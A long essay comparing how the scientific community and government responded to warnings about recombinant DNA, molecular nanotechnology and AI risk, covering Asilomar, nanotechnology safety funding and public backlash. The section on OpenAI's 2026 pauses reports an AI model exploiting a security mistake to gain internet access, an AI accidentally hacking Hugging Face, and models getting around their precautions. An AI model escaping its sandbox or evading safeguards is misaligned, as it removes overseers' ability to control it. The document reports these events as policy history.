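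The scientists would have faced a harder test if they had discovered that the whole field was too dangerous to continue. Grace finds it unclear whether they would have stopped, since they wanted to get back to their experiments and a significant minority believed that nobody should ever restrict science. Grace deserves credit for not giving the more encouraging answer that MIRI had an interest in, though MIRI said that nobody had separately vetted the study's conclusions.

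### Trust, and the meeting of 2025

Berg thought the conference had won biologists a great deal of public trust. They had pointed out a danger in their own work, stopped, and let journalists watch them argue. In *Taking responsibility*, a *Science* article for the fiftieth anniversary, Hurlbut (2025) disputes the lesson scientists have drawn from this. He argues that the meeting's real legacy was the idea that scientists should earn the public's trust by governing themselves. In his view, this idea protects their autonomy in the short run but ultimately produces "reactive distrust".

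Berg himself gave some evidence for the first half of this argument. *Trust in Science*, an article on the ethics of gene editing, quotes him admitting that researchers had "feared that a public debate would place crippling restrictions on molecular biology". People in Cambridge and Somerville resented hearing about the risks only after scientists had decided how to manage them. One Somerville alderman asked the company's scientists how they thought his residents felt, if the research had frightened experts only five years before.

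The second half is less certain. Vellucci distrusted Harvard long before he heard of recombinant DNA, so the quarrel in Cambridge might have happened without Asilomar. The quarrel also faded. When Biogen asked to expand in 1982, no residents came to object, although the Cambridge Fire Department later refused to enter the company's building during a false alarm for fear of what was inside. By then Cambridge had let ordinary residents help write the rules, and the city expected to benefit from the industry. Its experience fits Hurlbut's preference for public involvement better than it fits the idea that distrust was bound to grow.

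The organisers of an anniversary meeting at Asilomar in February 2025 tried to answer such criticism. About 300 people from 25 countries attended, including artists, social scientists, officials, representatives of indigenous organisations and 60 younger researchers. The historian Luis Campos, one of the organisers, told them that people remember the 1975 conference in three incompatible ways: as a model of responsibility, as a needless disruption of good science, and as an elite's attempt to escape regulation. The agenda this time included biological weapons, as well as AI in biology, organisms designed to live outside the laboratory, and "mirror life", which would be built from mirror images of natural molecules and might evade immune systems.

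The result was 27 separate statements, which the participants called "entreaties". Each needed the support of only about a tenth of those present. Making Science Public's *Asilomar 1975 and 2025* (2026) compares what people at the two meetings did with their words. In 1975 the scientists made a promise about their own conduct, which NIH could turn into a rule. In 2025 the participants mostly asked other people to act, so no regulator had a promise to enforce. According to the blog, the wider range of views was welcome but also made everyone harder to hold to account.

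That may be too hard on the 2025 meeting, which had far more subjects to cover and no single set of postponed experiments to decide on. In 1975 only a handful of laboratories could do the disputed work, and one agency paid for most of it in the United States. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan says in Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that the tools are now so cheap and widespread that it is hard to imagine such a meeting happening again. He has also come to believe that researchers should not be the only ones deciding how their science moves forward.

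## Nanotechnology: money for safety research without the people who warned

Eric Drexler did much to make nanotechnology famous and was among the first to warn that it could be catastrophic, but unlike the biologists who called for a moratorium in 1974, he did not keep control of his subject. During the 2000s the US government spent a growing amount on studying nanotechnology's safety and its effects on society. Most of the money went to questions Drexler had not raised, and one of the field's best-known scientists said the machines he described were impossible.

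"Nanotechnology" now covers almost any work that controls matter at a scale of about 1 to 100 nanometres. (A sheet of paper is about 100,000 nanometres thick.) Drexler, who says he introduced the word in the mid-1980s, meant something much more specific.

### Machines that build machines

Drexler was a research affiliate at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory when he published *Engines of Creation* in 1986. He imagined "assemblers", tiny devices that would build objects up from molecules by holding reactive molecules in precise positions, so that each chemical reaction happened where the designer wanted it. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) lists some of the benefits Drexler expected, including pollution-free manufacturing, near-immortality, and the settlement of the solar system. Drexler later called the idea "molecular manufacturing"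 because other scientists had begun to use "nanotechnology" for more ordinary work.

A machine that can build almost anything can also build a copy of itself. This would make production very cheap, but it also led to the fear of "grey goo", in which self-copying machines escape and turn everything around them into more machines. Suppose one such machine weighs a trillionth of a gram, about as much as a bacterium, and copies itself every hour. After 40 hours, about a trillion machines would together weigh one gram. They would weigh more than a tonne after 60 hours and more than a million tonnes after 80. People would have little time to stop the machines after noticing the problem. The growth would end when the machines ran out of energy or raw material, so grey goo would require machines that can consume ordinary matter, including living things.

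Drexler warned in a chapter called "Engines of Destruction" that self-copying assemblers, like thinking machines, could endanger humanity and all other life. He thought somebody would develop the technology regardless, so he did not ask anyone to stop the research. He saw the danger of abuse as a reason for the United States and its allies to pursue the research vigorously. OpenAI's founders reasoned much the same way about AI almost thirty years later.

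### A national programme and an essay in Wired

The government's interest grew quickly in the 1990s. According to Bennett and Sarewitz, the National Science Foundation started its first nanoscale programme in 1991 with about $6 million, and a working group of government agencies followed in 1998. The group's work led to the National Nanotechnology Initiative (NNI) in 2000. The NNI coordinates research across many federal agencies but does not award grants itself.

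Nanotechnology's supporters promised "the next industrial revolution", and some of that promise came from Drexler. Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, was a leading advocate of a national programme, and said that reading Drexler's *Engines of Creation* in 1991 had started his own work on nanotechnology. The New Atlantis (2004), a magazine that took Drexler's side, argued that politicians, too, had molecular manufacturing in mind when they funded the research, rather than products such as stain-free trousers.

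In April 2000, as the initiative was taking shape, Bill Joy published the most famous warning about nanotechnology. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), an essay for Wired magazine, argued that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology threatened to make humans "an endangered species". Joy said his unease began with a 1998 conversation with the inventor Ray Kurzweil. He was co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems and had co-chaired a presidential committee on information technology. Like Musk in 2014, he was a respected technologist warning mostly about other people's fields. By July he had been on CNN, and Karin (2000), who ran a supercomputing partnership, reported that the essay was "getting a lot of buzz".

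Michael Crichton's bestselling 2002 novel *Prey* dramatized the fear with swarms of bacteria-sized robots that can reduce anything to sludge. Ball's *Nanotechnology in fact and fiction* traces these robots back to Drexler.

To justify the money, nanotechnology's supporters now had to say that it would transform the world, but to calm people down they had to say that it was nothing very new. Sparrow (2007), in *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious*, found that enthusiasts often tried to make both claims. One way to avoid the contradiction was to keep promising a revolution but deny that the frightening part of it was possible.

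### Drexler against Smalley

Smalley argued in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that an assembler would need many tiny "fingers" to control all the atoms in a reaction. The fingers would themselves be made of atoms, so they would be too fat to fit into the space. They would also be too sticky to let go of what they had picked up.

Drexler replied in an open letter in 2003. *Chemical & Engineering News*, the magazine of the American Chemical Society, printed it on 1 December with three further letters. He wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. His assemblers, much like enzymes in living cells, would position whole molecules and let them react through ordinary chemistry.

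Smalley accepted that enzymes can do precise chemistry, but pointed out that known enzymes work in water. Living things can make wood and bone this way, but not steel or silicon crystals, and a machine with the same limits could not build a radio or a laser. If Drexler had in mind a kind of enzyme that worked without water, Smalley asked him to explain its chemistry.

Drexler answered that his "nanofactories" would work like ordinary factories, with computers, conveyors and positioning devices, and would contain no enzymes or swarms of roaming robots. Molecules would meet only where the machinery brought them together, which would prevent most unwanted reactions. The factories would also be extremely productive, because parts a million times smaller can move a million times as often.

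In the last letter, Smalley said that pushing two molecules together produces a reaction, but usually the wrong one. He argued that guiding the reaction properly takes a large group of surrounding atoms, something very like an enzyme, and that enzymes need a liquid. He had never seen a convincing argument that a robot arm could reliably perform more than "a very, very short list" of reactions.

Drexler was right to reject Smalley's objection about fingers, because it applied to a design Drexler had not proposed. Smalley's later question was much better, and Drexler answered it mostly by describing a factory and referring to his 1992 book, *Nanosystems*. But a short list of known reactions shows that the technology would be hard to build, not that it breaks a law of nature, so Smalley's argument did not support his conclusion that the idea "cannot work".

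The two men also disagreed about what the public could safely hear. According to Baum, Smalley believed that speculation about dangers threatened public support for nanotechnology. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to prepare society for advanced technologies, says Smalley dismissed the danger because he feared for government funding after Joy's essay. Drexler warned in his open letter that false reassurance would fail and expose other scientists to "a destructive backlash".

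Smalley ended by telling Drexler, "You and people around you have scared our children." He had recently spoken to about 700 schoolchildren near Houston, who wrote essays beforehand. In nearly half of the 30 best essays, the students assumed that self-copying robots were possible, and most of those students were deeply worried. Smalley's distress seems sincere, but he could have wanted to protect both children and a research budget. His chemical arguments have to be judged separately from his motives.

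The magazine also played a part in the dispute. In *Bounding an emerging technology*, Kaplan and Radin (2011) studied what they call "para-scientific media", publications close to the scientific journals that also address business, government and a wider public. They argue that such publications recruited Drexler and Smalley to turn a complicated set of uncertainties into two opposed views, which attracted readers and influenced policy and research. The feature's title and its "Point-Counterpoint" format support this argument. Both men thought the benefits of nanotechnology could be almost limitless, and they agreed that fingers could not place single atoms, but a reader could easily miss this. The dispute began before the feature, however. Smalley had attacked the idea two years earlier, and Drexler had already put his letter on the Foresight Institute's website.

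Drexler was at a disadvantage with other scientists before the debate began. MIT Technology Review reported that mainstream researchers thought less of the Foresight Institute because of its fringe connections, particularly to cryonics, whose followers pay to be frozen after death. AI safety later suffered in the same way from its transhumanist origins. The disagreement also partly followed disciplinary lines. Ralph Merkle, a computer scientist and a director of the institute, said that computer scientists were "very comfortable" with assemblers, but admitted that many chemists and physicists would take time to convince.

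Drexler had asked Smalley to support an independent review of molecular manufacturing. He got something close to it in the National Research Council's *A Matter of Size* (2006). Congress had asked the council only whether "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves into structures, could be used for manufacturing, but the council's committee also considered more general systems for building complex objects with molecular precision. According to the Foresight Institute's *National Academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*, the committee found that self-assembly worked for simple materials and devices but that nobody had demonstrated it for more complex ones. It thought that biological systems working outside a cell might be a model for future manufacturing, though their reliability was very hard to predict. These findings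 did not rule out molecular manufacturing, but they gave no reason to expect grey goo soon.

### What Congress paid for

President Bush signed the *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* in 2003, two days after the magazine published the exchange. Fisher and Mahajan say it contains two "dueling" policies. Congress wanted rapid development and quick transfer to industry, but it also wanted scientists to consider "ethical, legal, environmental, and other appropriate societal concerns" as they worked. The act called for public discussions such as citizens' panels, and for an "American Nanotechnology Preparedness Center" to study nanotechnology's effects on society.

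Drexler's and Joy's fears did get into the law. Congress listed the use of nanotechnology to develop "artificial intelligence which exceeds human capacity" among the concerns to consider, more than ten years before Hawking and Musk warned about AI. It also asked the National Research Council to assess whether self-replicating machines and their release into nature required guidelines. But the act's main purpose was to fund research. It authorised almost $3.7 billion for five agencies over four years, including about $25 million, or less than 1%, for the Environmental Protection Agency.

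The concern then split into parts, and most of the money went to the parts that ordinary scientists could study.

| Concern | Who pressed it | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| Self-copying machines | Drexler and Joy | Asked for studies as part of a single review |
| Toxic nanoparticles | Mainly health and safety researchers | Spent more than $1.3 billion from 2005 to 2021 |
| Effects on society, such as lost privacy or jobs | The NNI's planners, then Congress | Funded university centres, education and public events |

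The historian Cyrus Mody makes the strongest claim for the warnings' influence, writing in *The larger world of nano* (2008) that the act's requirements concerning society were meant "in large part" to help scientists counteract Joy and Crichton. But he also says that planners wanted social research before the NNI began, partly because they thought a similar programme had prevented trouble for the Human Genome Project. The warnings probably made Congress more insistent on research it might well have funded anyway.

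The people who had warned about nanotechnology had even less to do with the toxicology. The National Nanotechnology Initiative's *A look back at the NNI's interagency nanoEHS research collaboration* traces this work partly to scientists who already studied ultrafine particles in polluted air and suspected that manufactured particles of the same size might do similar damage. Early studies suggested that a particle's size, surface area and surface chemistry might help predict its toxicity. Researchers could measure these properties, but they could not run comparable experiments on the machines described in the warnings because those machines did not exist.

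### Counting the safety money

The safety budget grew from a low base. The figures below for 2005 and 2014–16 come from the National Nanotechnology Initiative, and those for 2006 and 2010 from GAO, which audits the government for Congress.

| Financial year | Research on environmental, health and safety risks | Share of federal nanotechnology research |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | $35 million | Not given |
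| 2006 | $38 million | 3% |
| 2010 | $90 million | About 5% |
| 2014–16 | About $100 million a year | Not given |

By 2010 the United States was spending more on nanotechnology safety research than all other countries combined, according to the National Nanotechnology Initiative's *Fact Sheet* (2010). Some specialists wanted more. Maynard (2008) told a House of Representatives committee that safety should get at least 10% of the research budget. The government put the share at nearly 10% in its 2017 budget request, but only by including related work from some of its other programmes.

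These figures are less reliable than they look. The Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, a research institute in Washington, checked the NNI's claim that agencies had spent $68 million on safety research in 2006. According to Mody, it found that the NNI had wrongly included $55 million and left out $8 million. That leaves $21 million, less than a third of the original claim. GAO (2008) gave a figure of $37.7 million for the same year, and GAO later found problems with the way agencies reported these sums. Ten years later, Farquhar had similar trouble deciding what to count as AI safety.

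Social research got less money than safety research. For 2009 the government planned $76.4 million for environmental, health and safety work, and $40.7 million for education, public outreach and social research combined. The $40.7 million helped to pay for two centres for nanotechnology in society, at Arizona State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. Smaller groups worked at South Carolina, UCLA and Harvard. Hardly anyone had studied nanotechnology and society before 2003, but by 2008 the field had its own journal, *Nanoethics*, and a professional society.

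The centres held events where the public could question scientists, and collected evidence. In one survey, a team associated with the Santa Barbara centre asked 82 laboratories and manufacturers around the world about their nanomaterials. Of these, 43% saw no special risks, 30% described some, and 15% did not know. Organisations that believed there were special risks were more likely to monitor their workplaces and to handle nanomaterial waste separately. Belief in a hazard plausibly leads people to take precautions, though careful organisations may simply notice more risks.

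Some nanoscientists disliked the whole effort. A few directors of research centres reportedly feared that studying society would teach people to worry about risks instead of hearing about benefits.

### A revolt that scientists expected

Smalley and Drexler each accused the other of inviting a public backlash, and many of their colleagues expected one too. The sociologist Arie Rip thought they had little evidence for this expectation. In *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006), he uses "folk theory" to mean a general belief that people act on without having checked it systematically.

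The most influential of these beliefs was that the public greets a new technology with "wow" and later turns to "yuck", as it supposedly had with genetically modified crops. The chemist Vicki Colvin told Congress in 2003 that the nanotechnology field should learn from this pattern. *Nanophobia-phobia?* (2006), on the Santa Barbara centre's blog, reports Rip's objection that critics of genetic engineering were there from the beginning. The 1976 arguments in Cambridge support him, because they started years before anyone could buy a genetically modified crop.

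Rip called the scientists' fear of public fear "nanophobia-phobia". His best example, according to *Quaint folk notions of nanotechnologists*, was the widespread worry among insiders that a film of *Prey* would turn people against the field. Yet a survey had found that people who knew the book had more favourable views of nanotechnology than those who did not, though they were somewhat less willing to trust business leaders in the industry to reduce the risks. People who choose a thriller about robots may already like technology, so the novel may not have changed their views, but the finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that the story was frightening the country. Rip had found something similar in 1982 among chemists, who overestimated the public's hostility to chemistry.

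Most people had no strong opinion about nanotechnology because they had barely heard of it. Gaskell, Ten Eyck and colleagues (2005), in *Imagining nanotechnology*, asked whether it would improve our way of life. In the United States, 50% said yes and 35% did not know, compared with 29% and 53% in Europe.

People who did worry often worried about something else. A 2007 survey asked 1,015 American adults and 363 leading American nanoscientists what they thought nanotechnology might lead to.

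| Possible result | Public | Nanoscientists |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of privacy | 44% | 30% |
| Loss of American jobs | 38% | 6% |
| An arms race | 33% | 15% |
| New health problems | 20% | 30% |

Health was the only issue that worried the scientists more than the public, and it received most of the safety money. Mody, who reports these figures, suggests that scientists naturally think of risks they can study in a laboratory. He thought toxicology deserved the money but doubted that the research would reassure people whose main concern was who controlled the technology. At public events in Britain, Robert Doubleday of Cambridge found that participants liked the technology but distrusted the companies and regulators in charge of it.

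The scientists were not especially well informed about the risks either. Maria Powell of the University of Wisconsin interviewed a number of them, mostly physicists and chemists, about two years before the 2007 survey. Several insisted that the concerns had no scientific merit and came from activists or "ill-informed Luddites". Nearly all the interviewees had learned what they knew about nanoparticle toxicity from outlets like the New York Times and CNN, and only one had read peer-reviewed papers on it.

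The revolt had not come by 2008. The ETC Group, a campaigning organisation, got a lot of press for its opposition, but Greenpeace and the Environmental Defense Fund were cautiously optimistic about the technology's environmental benefits. Only about half of mass-media articles mentioned effects on society, and among those, positive articles outnumbered negative ones by more than three to one. When a German manufacturer recalled a cleaning product called Magic Nano in 2006, many specialists in communication and politics wrongly assumed that the recall would destroy public confidence.

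The NNI says that its attention to responsible development helped the public to accept nanotechnology. But people who had heard little about nanotechnology had presumably heard even less about research into its toxicity, so the research can hardly have reassured many of them directly. It may have helped indirectly, if it kept a dangerous product off the market or gave environmental groups a reason to be patient. A simpler explanation for the calm is that the products were mostly things like better coatings and electronics, which gave people little reason to protest.

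### What the money produced, and the programme in 2026

The research produced useful knowledge, though not the kind Drexler had wanted. The government paid for two large centres on the environmental effects of nanomaterials, led by Duke University and UCLA, and for two groups of projects on human health. Scientists worked out how to find manufactured silver particles in river mud and how to test the particles people encounter, which differ from fresh ones in a laboratory. In 2022 the Food and Drug Administration issued final guidance for companies whose medicines contain nanomaterials. The National Nanotechnology Initiative admits that many of the questions it set in 2011 "remain incompletely answered", and that newer, more complex materials have raised others.

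Some of the most valuable results concern materials that nobody makes on purpose. Researchers now use the same instruments to look for tiny plastic fragments in human organs and to study wildfire smoke and 3D printer fumes. At the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a method developed for carbon nanotubes helped scientists identify plastic particles from human brain, liver and kidney tissue. Toxicology was a safer investment than research on self-copying machines would have been, because it was useful whether or not the original fear was justified.

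The wider programme's founding law authorised money only up to 2008. The Congressional Research Service's *Nanotechnology* (2015) records that attempts at a comprehensive renewal failed in three Congresses, but agencies kept funding the programme from their ordinary budgets. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026) puts the total since 2001 at nearly $47 billion, including the request for 2026.

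That request would cut safety work much more sharply than the rest. The table's figures for "responsible development" cover ethical and social questions as well as health and the environment, so they are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

| Financial year | All nanotechnology | Responsible development | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2,248 million | $53.9 million | 2.4% |
| 2025 (estimate) | $2,122 million | $49.1 million | 2.3% |
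| 2026 (request) | $1,449 million | $15.5 million | 1.1% |

The president's request would cut the whole programme by about a third from its 2025 level, and responsible development by more than two thirds. The occupational safety institute's nanotechnology budget, which was $10.5 million in 2024, would fall to zero. Congress decides what agencies can spend, so these cuts are only proposals. The National Science and Technology Council still calls this work "critical to maintaining public confidence", but the size of the proposed cut suggests that the government does not expect a public revolt.

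The National Academies' 2025 review of the initiative was mostly about laboratories and equipment. It recommended that Congress renew the programme as the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure" and improve access to instruments and trained staff. That focus suits a field that has largely become part of other industries, such as computer chips and medicine.

Some of the original safety questions are still open. Much of Smalley's research in 2003 was on carbon nanotubes. The National Institute of Environmental Health Sciences' plans for 2025 and 2026 still included finishing its studies of whether long-term exposure to one type of carbon nanotube causes cancer.

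## What the three episodes show about legitimacy and backlash

The AI warnings resembled the nanotechnology dispute more than the one over recombinant DNA. Both the AI and nanotechnology warnings were about machines that nobody had built, and few of the people who gave them did the research that alarmed them. The biologists who warned about recombinant DNA in 1974 differed in almost every way that might explain why their colleagues listened.

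| Factor | Recombinant DNA, 1971–77 | Nanotechnology, 1986–2008 | AI, 2014–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the people who warned work in the field? | Yes, and some ran laboratories that could do the experiments | Drexler popularised the field, but many chemists rejected his version of it; Joy was a computer scientist | Mostly not, though Russell did |
| How concrete was the danger? | Particular experiments with known viruses and bacteria | Self-copying machines that did not exist; later, particles that did | Machines that did not exist |
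| What did they ask for? | A pause in two kinds of experiment, then safety rules | Drexler wanted vigorous research; Joy wanted people to give up the most dangerous kinds | Mainly research on safety |
| Who controlled the money? | Mostly NIH in the United States | Congress and several federal agencies | Companies, plus a few private donors for safety work |
| Who or what did the organisers leave out? | Local residents, weapons and human genetic engineering | Drexler's machines, for the most part | The public, and, according to critics, victims of existing systems |
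| How large were the commercial stakes? | Small, but the first patent application came in 1974 | Large promises and modest products | Already large |
| Where did the backlash come from? | Some biologists, and the city of Cambridge | Mainly scientists who thought Drexler was scaring people | AI researchers, a Washington think tank and critics of biased algorithms |

Five general lessons are tempting. Each fits at least one of the episodes well, and none fits all three.

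### Do warnings from inside a field win compliance sooner?

Many biologists protested the moratorium that Berg's group requested in a July 1974 letter, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed it. The signers' prominence must have helped. Grace quotes the historian Sheldon Krimsky as saying that their names read "like a Who's Who in molecular biology". Drexler had no such standing among chemists. His book came out in 1986, and Congress did not ask for a study of self-copying machines until 2003.

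This lesson fails for AI. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, both leading AI researchers, signed FLI's March 2023 letter requesting a six-month pause in training the largest models. Felstead (2026) writes in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the letter "changed nothing". Musk, an outsider, had done much better in 2015, partly because he was offering funding. Nearly 300 research teams applied for his AI safety grants within about six weeks.

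Control over the research seems to matter more than expertise when people call for a halt. Several people who signed the 1974 letter could begin the moratorium by stopping their own experiments. Bengio and Russell, who signed the 2023 letter, worked at universities, but the models they were worried about belonged to companies. The biologists also put off only a small part of their research, for about seven months, whereas the 2023 letter asked companies to interrupt the work their investors were paying for. Joy had asked for even more in 2000, and there is no sign that any laboratory gave up its research as a result.

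### Does safety money go to established researchers?

This is a fair description of nanotechnology. Toxicologists and other health researchers received more than a billion dollars, while only part of one review was about Drexler's machines.

By contrast, Bostrom's centre and MIRI together received about $1.8 million of the first AI safety grants, more than a quarter of the money, although most of the winners were university researchers who had given no famous warning. Open Philanthropy later funded a centre led by Russell, an established researcher who was also one of the first people to warn about AI. It also gave $30 million to OpenAI while Musk was co-chair.

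The most likely reason for the difference is who was paying. Musk and Open Philanthropy were spending private money, already took the argument about superintelligence seriously, and wanted to support people who had worked on it. Congress had to justify its spending to people who did not share Drexler's fears, and agencies could judge a proposal to expose cells to nanoparticles by ordinary scientific standards. This is a guess based on only one public programme and a few private donors.

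The recombinant DNA case can't test the lesson, because the people who warned were the established researchers. They did obtain some money for safety. According to Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics*, some of them went home from Asilomar and told university leaders that their work now required new secure facilities, so warning about their own research could get them better laboratories.

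### Does narrowing the question buy agreement and store up distrust?

Baltimore and Berg won agreement in 1975 by narrowing the discussion to laboratory accidents. The people who planned nanotechnology research also found it easier to agree on studying particles than on whether assemblers were possible.

FLI got agreement in 2015 by nearly the opposite method, an open letter so broad that people could sign it with quite different dangers in mind. The biologists had to settle what precautions each kind of experiment needed, but the AI researchers could put off their disagreements. The letter's vagueness made it quicker to agree on, but also meant that it set no requirements for anyone to comply with.

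Hurlbut's prediction that distrust follows when scientists govern themselves fits the evidence less well. The dispute in Cambridge partly supports him. But by his reasoning, nanotechnology should also have produced plenty of distrust, and the public barely noticed that most of the safety money went to questions Drexler had not raised.

Excluding people from a discussion may be more dangerous than excluding topics from it. The residents of Cambridge resented hearing about the laboratory so late, but they accepted the scientists' narrow agenda. Opposition faded once residents had helped write the rules, though the promise of jobs may also have contributed.

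### Do researchers fear a backlash more than it occurs?

Nanoscientists certainly did, and so did AI researchers in 2015 and 2016. Some of the AI researchers worried that the field would lose its funding because of talk about superintelligence, but investment rose.

The biologists had better grounds for their fear. Many of them expected "heavy legislation" from Congress if they failed to agree on guidelines, according to Harvard International Review's *The Asilomar Conference and Contemporary AI Controversies*. Congress considered several bills, and Cambridge suspended some of the research for months. The biologists overestimated how severe the restrictions would be, but they were right that people outside science would try to impose some.

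They also acted on the fear by writing their own rules, so it is hard to say whether they had exaggerated the threat or reduced it. One would expect a calm public in either case. For nanotechnology, exaggeration is the more plausible explanation, because so few people had heard of the researchers' precautions.

Over a longer period, the AI researchers' forecast looks too crude to judge right or wrong. They imagined a frightened public turning against AI, and by 2026 several leading Democrats were calling for sweeping regulation. But people who wanted to slow AI down also faced a backlash. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that President Trump described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". Hardly anyone worried about such opposition in 2016, because almost no one was proposing to slow AI down.

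### Does a halt hold only where somebody can enforce it?

The 1974 moratorium is a clear counterexample, since American scientists kept to it without any enforcement. NIH's control over grants became important in 1976, when the short pause gave way to detailed rules that thousands of scientists would have to follow for years. A researcher who is sure that an experiment is harmless may postpone it for seven months out of respect for colleagues, but the prospect of losing a grant is a stronger reason to keep complying after that.

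According to Quartz, Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that the scientists could act together because most recombinant DNA researchers in the 1970s worked in public institutions, and so could meet and speak freely. He contrasted this with later issues in science, many of which involved economic self-interest. Quartz applied the comparison to AI in 2023, noting that most AI scientists work for private companies and that OpenAI was keeping the details of GPT-4's training secret partly for competitive reasons.

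Berg's contrast is a little too sharp. Scientists from companies including Merck, General Electric and Searle attended Asilomar in 1975, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) describes how one early gene-transfer experiment raised both safety fears and commercial hopes. But in 1975 the commercial benefits were still mostly hopes. NIH had no shareholders and lost no sales when it slowed an experiment. AI companies' investors, the nearest equivalent to NIH, usually lose money if work stops.

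#### OpenAI's pauses

Even so, OpenAI halted some of its most important work twice in 2026 without being ordered to. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives two reasons for the first pause. The company's AI had accidentally hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, and early evidence suggested that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have critical cyberattack abilities. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer.

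The second pause came in September, after a research model exploited a mistake in OpenAI's security settings and briefly gained limited internet access. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). On 28 September it also announced that it was delaying the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar".

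These pauses were expensive. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. The pauses show that a private company can stop despite the expense if its own systems frighten it enough, much as Berg dropped his experiment in 1971.

But OpenAI also decided for itself when to start again. It resumed training on 1 October, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. Three weeks later two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several new vulnerabilities in its internal systems. This shows the weakness of a halt in which the company that wants to resume also judges whether resuming is safe. It does not prove that OpenAI resumed too early, since the flaws may have been minor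 and the company had invited people to look for more.

#### When agreeing to stop may be illegal

A pause by one company also lets its competitors catch up. Anthropic said in 2026 that it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Felstead, a specialist in antitrust law, thinks that a joint pause may be the most valuable safety measure available to the industry but that Anthropic's lawyers might have good reason to advise against it.

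Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law on agreements between competitors, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, but they condemn a few kinds automatically, whatever the reason for them. One standard example is an agreement between competitors to limit output, and a joint pause looks very similar. Felstead considers several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer pauses when its model fails a test for dangerous abilities, and the other developers then pause work on similar models.

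| Who decides on the pause | Legal risk | Practical weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each company, for itself | Low, because there is no agreement | Competitors can carry on |
| An auditor with a separate contract with each company | Moderate, because one company's failed test still stops another's work | Companies might refuse or cancel the contract |
| The companies, in a formal agreement | High | Each needs proof that the others have stopped |
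| Congress, by setting limits in law | Low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy | No such law is in prospect |

The companies are more likely to keep to a pause if they make firm commitments, notify and check on each other, and punish anyone who cheats, but those arrangements are also the best evidence that an agreement exists. Arguing that the pause is for safety may not protect them, since the Supreme Court once rejected an engineering association's argument that competitive bidding would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic about catastrophic risks from AI, but a company would have to risk years of litigation and triple damages to find out.

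On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, and that they had mostly done so on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for cooperation and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly agreed with him. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs said the slowdown would give consumers less for their money.

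The dates do not help the plaintiffs' case much. OpenAI announced its first pause nearly four weeks before Amodei's essay, and the second was a response to a security failure, so neither looks like the result of a bargain. The plaintiffs will presumably also have to show that the four men made an agreement, rather than merely expressed similar opinions on the same day. Their lead lawyer did not dispute the danger, saying AI "could kill us all" if companies controlled safety through "private self-serving agreements". The plaintiffs also did not object to the companies asking for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Like the residents of Cambridge, they were complaining partly about who got to decide.

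Amodei anticipated the legal problem and asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that the companies could begin without one. Senator Josh Hawley had said in a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would grant such powerful companies an exemption. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in late 2024, as Just Security notes, though they have since opened an inquiry into new ones. The acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division said in Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) that he wanted to make sure companies weren't "running afoul of information-sharing and collaboration".

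In 1976 a federal agency enforced a scientific agreement by making it a condition of grants. Fifty years later, federal law lets customers sue companies that reach such an agreement. Some halts may not need enforcement, but a long halt by competing companies probably needs a law that either requires or clearly permits it.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

The three cases differ in seven ways, so they can support many theories. The biologists were insiders, named particular experiments, asked for little and had one main funder, and nobody can tell from their success which of these mattered most. The cases also influenced one another, so they are not independent tests. FLI copied the biologists' choice of meeting place, and nanotechnology's planners tried to avoid what they thought had happened to genetically modified crops.

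People also remember these cases because they were dramatic. Hurlbut calls the 1975 conference "near-mythic" and objects to its use as a model. Grace reasonably chose it to find out whether an effort that looked as difficult as AI safety could succeed. But it can't show how often such efforts succeed, because people rarely write histories of ignored warnings about dangers that never arrived.

The harms also differed in kind. Grace points out that doctors would have fought a new laboratory disease with familiar tools such as gloves, quarantine and hospitals. Some feared outcomes of AI, such as government by machines, have no standard response. A microbe also does not understand the precautions against it, whereas some of OpenAI's models have already found ways around the precautions placed on them.

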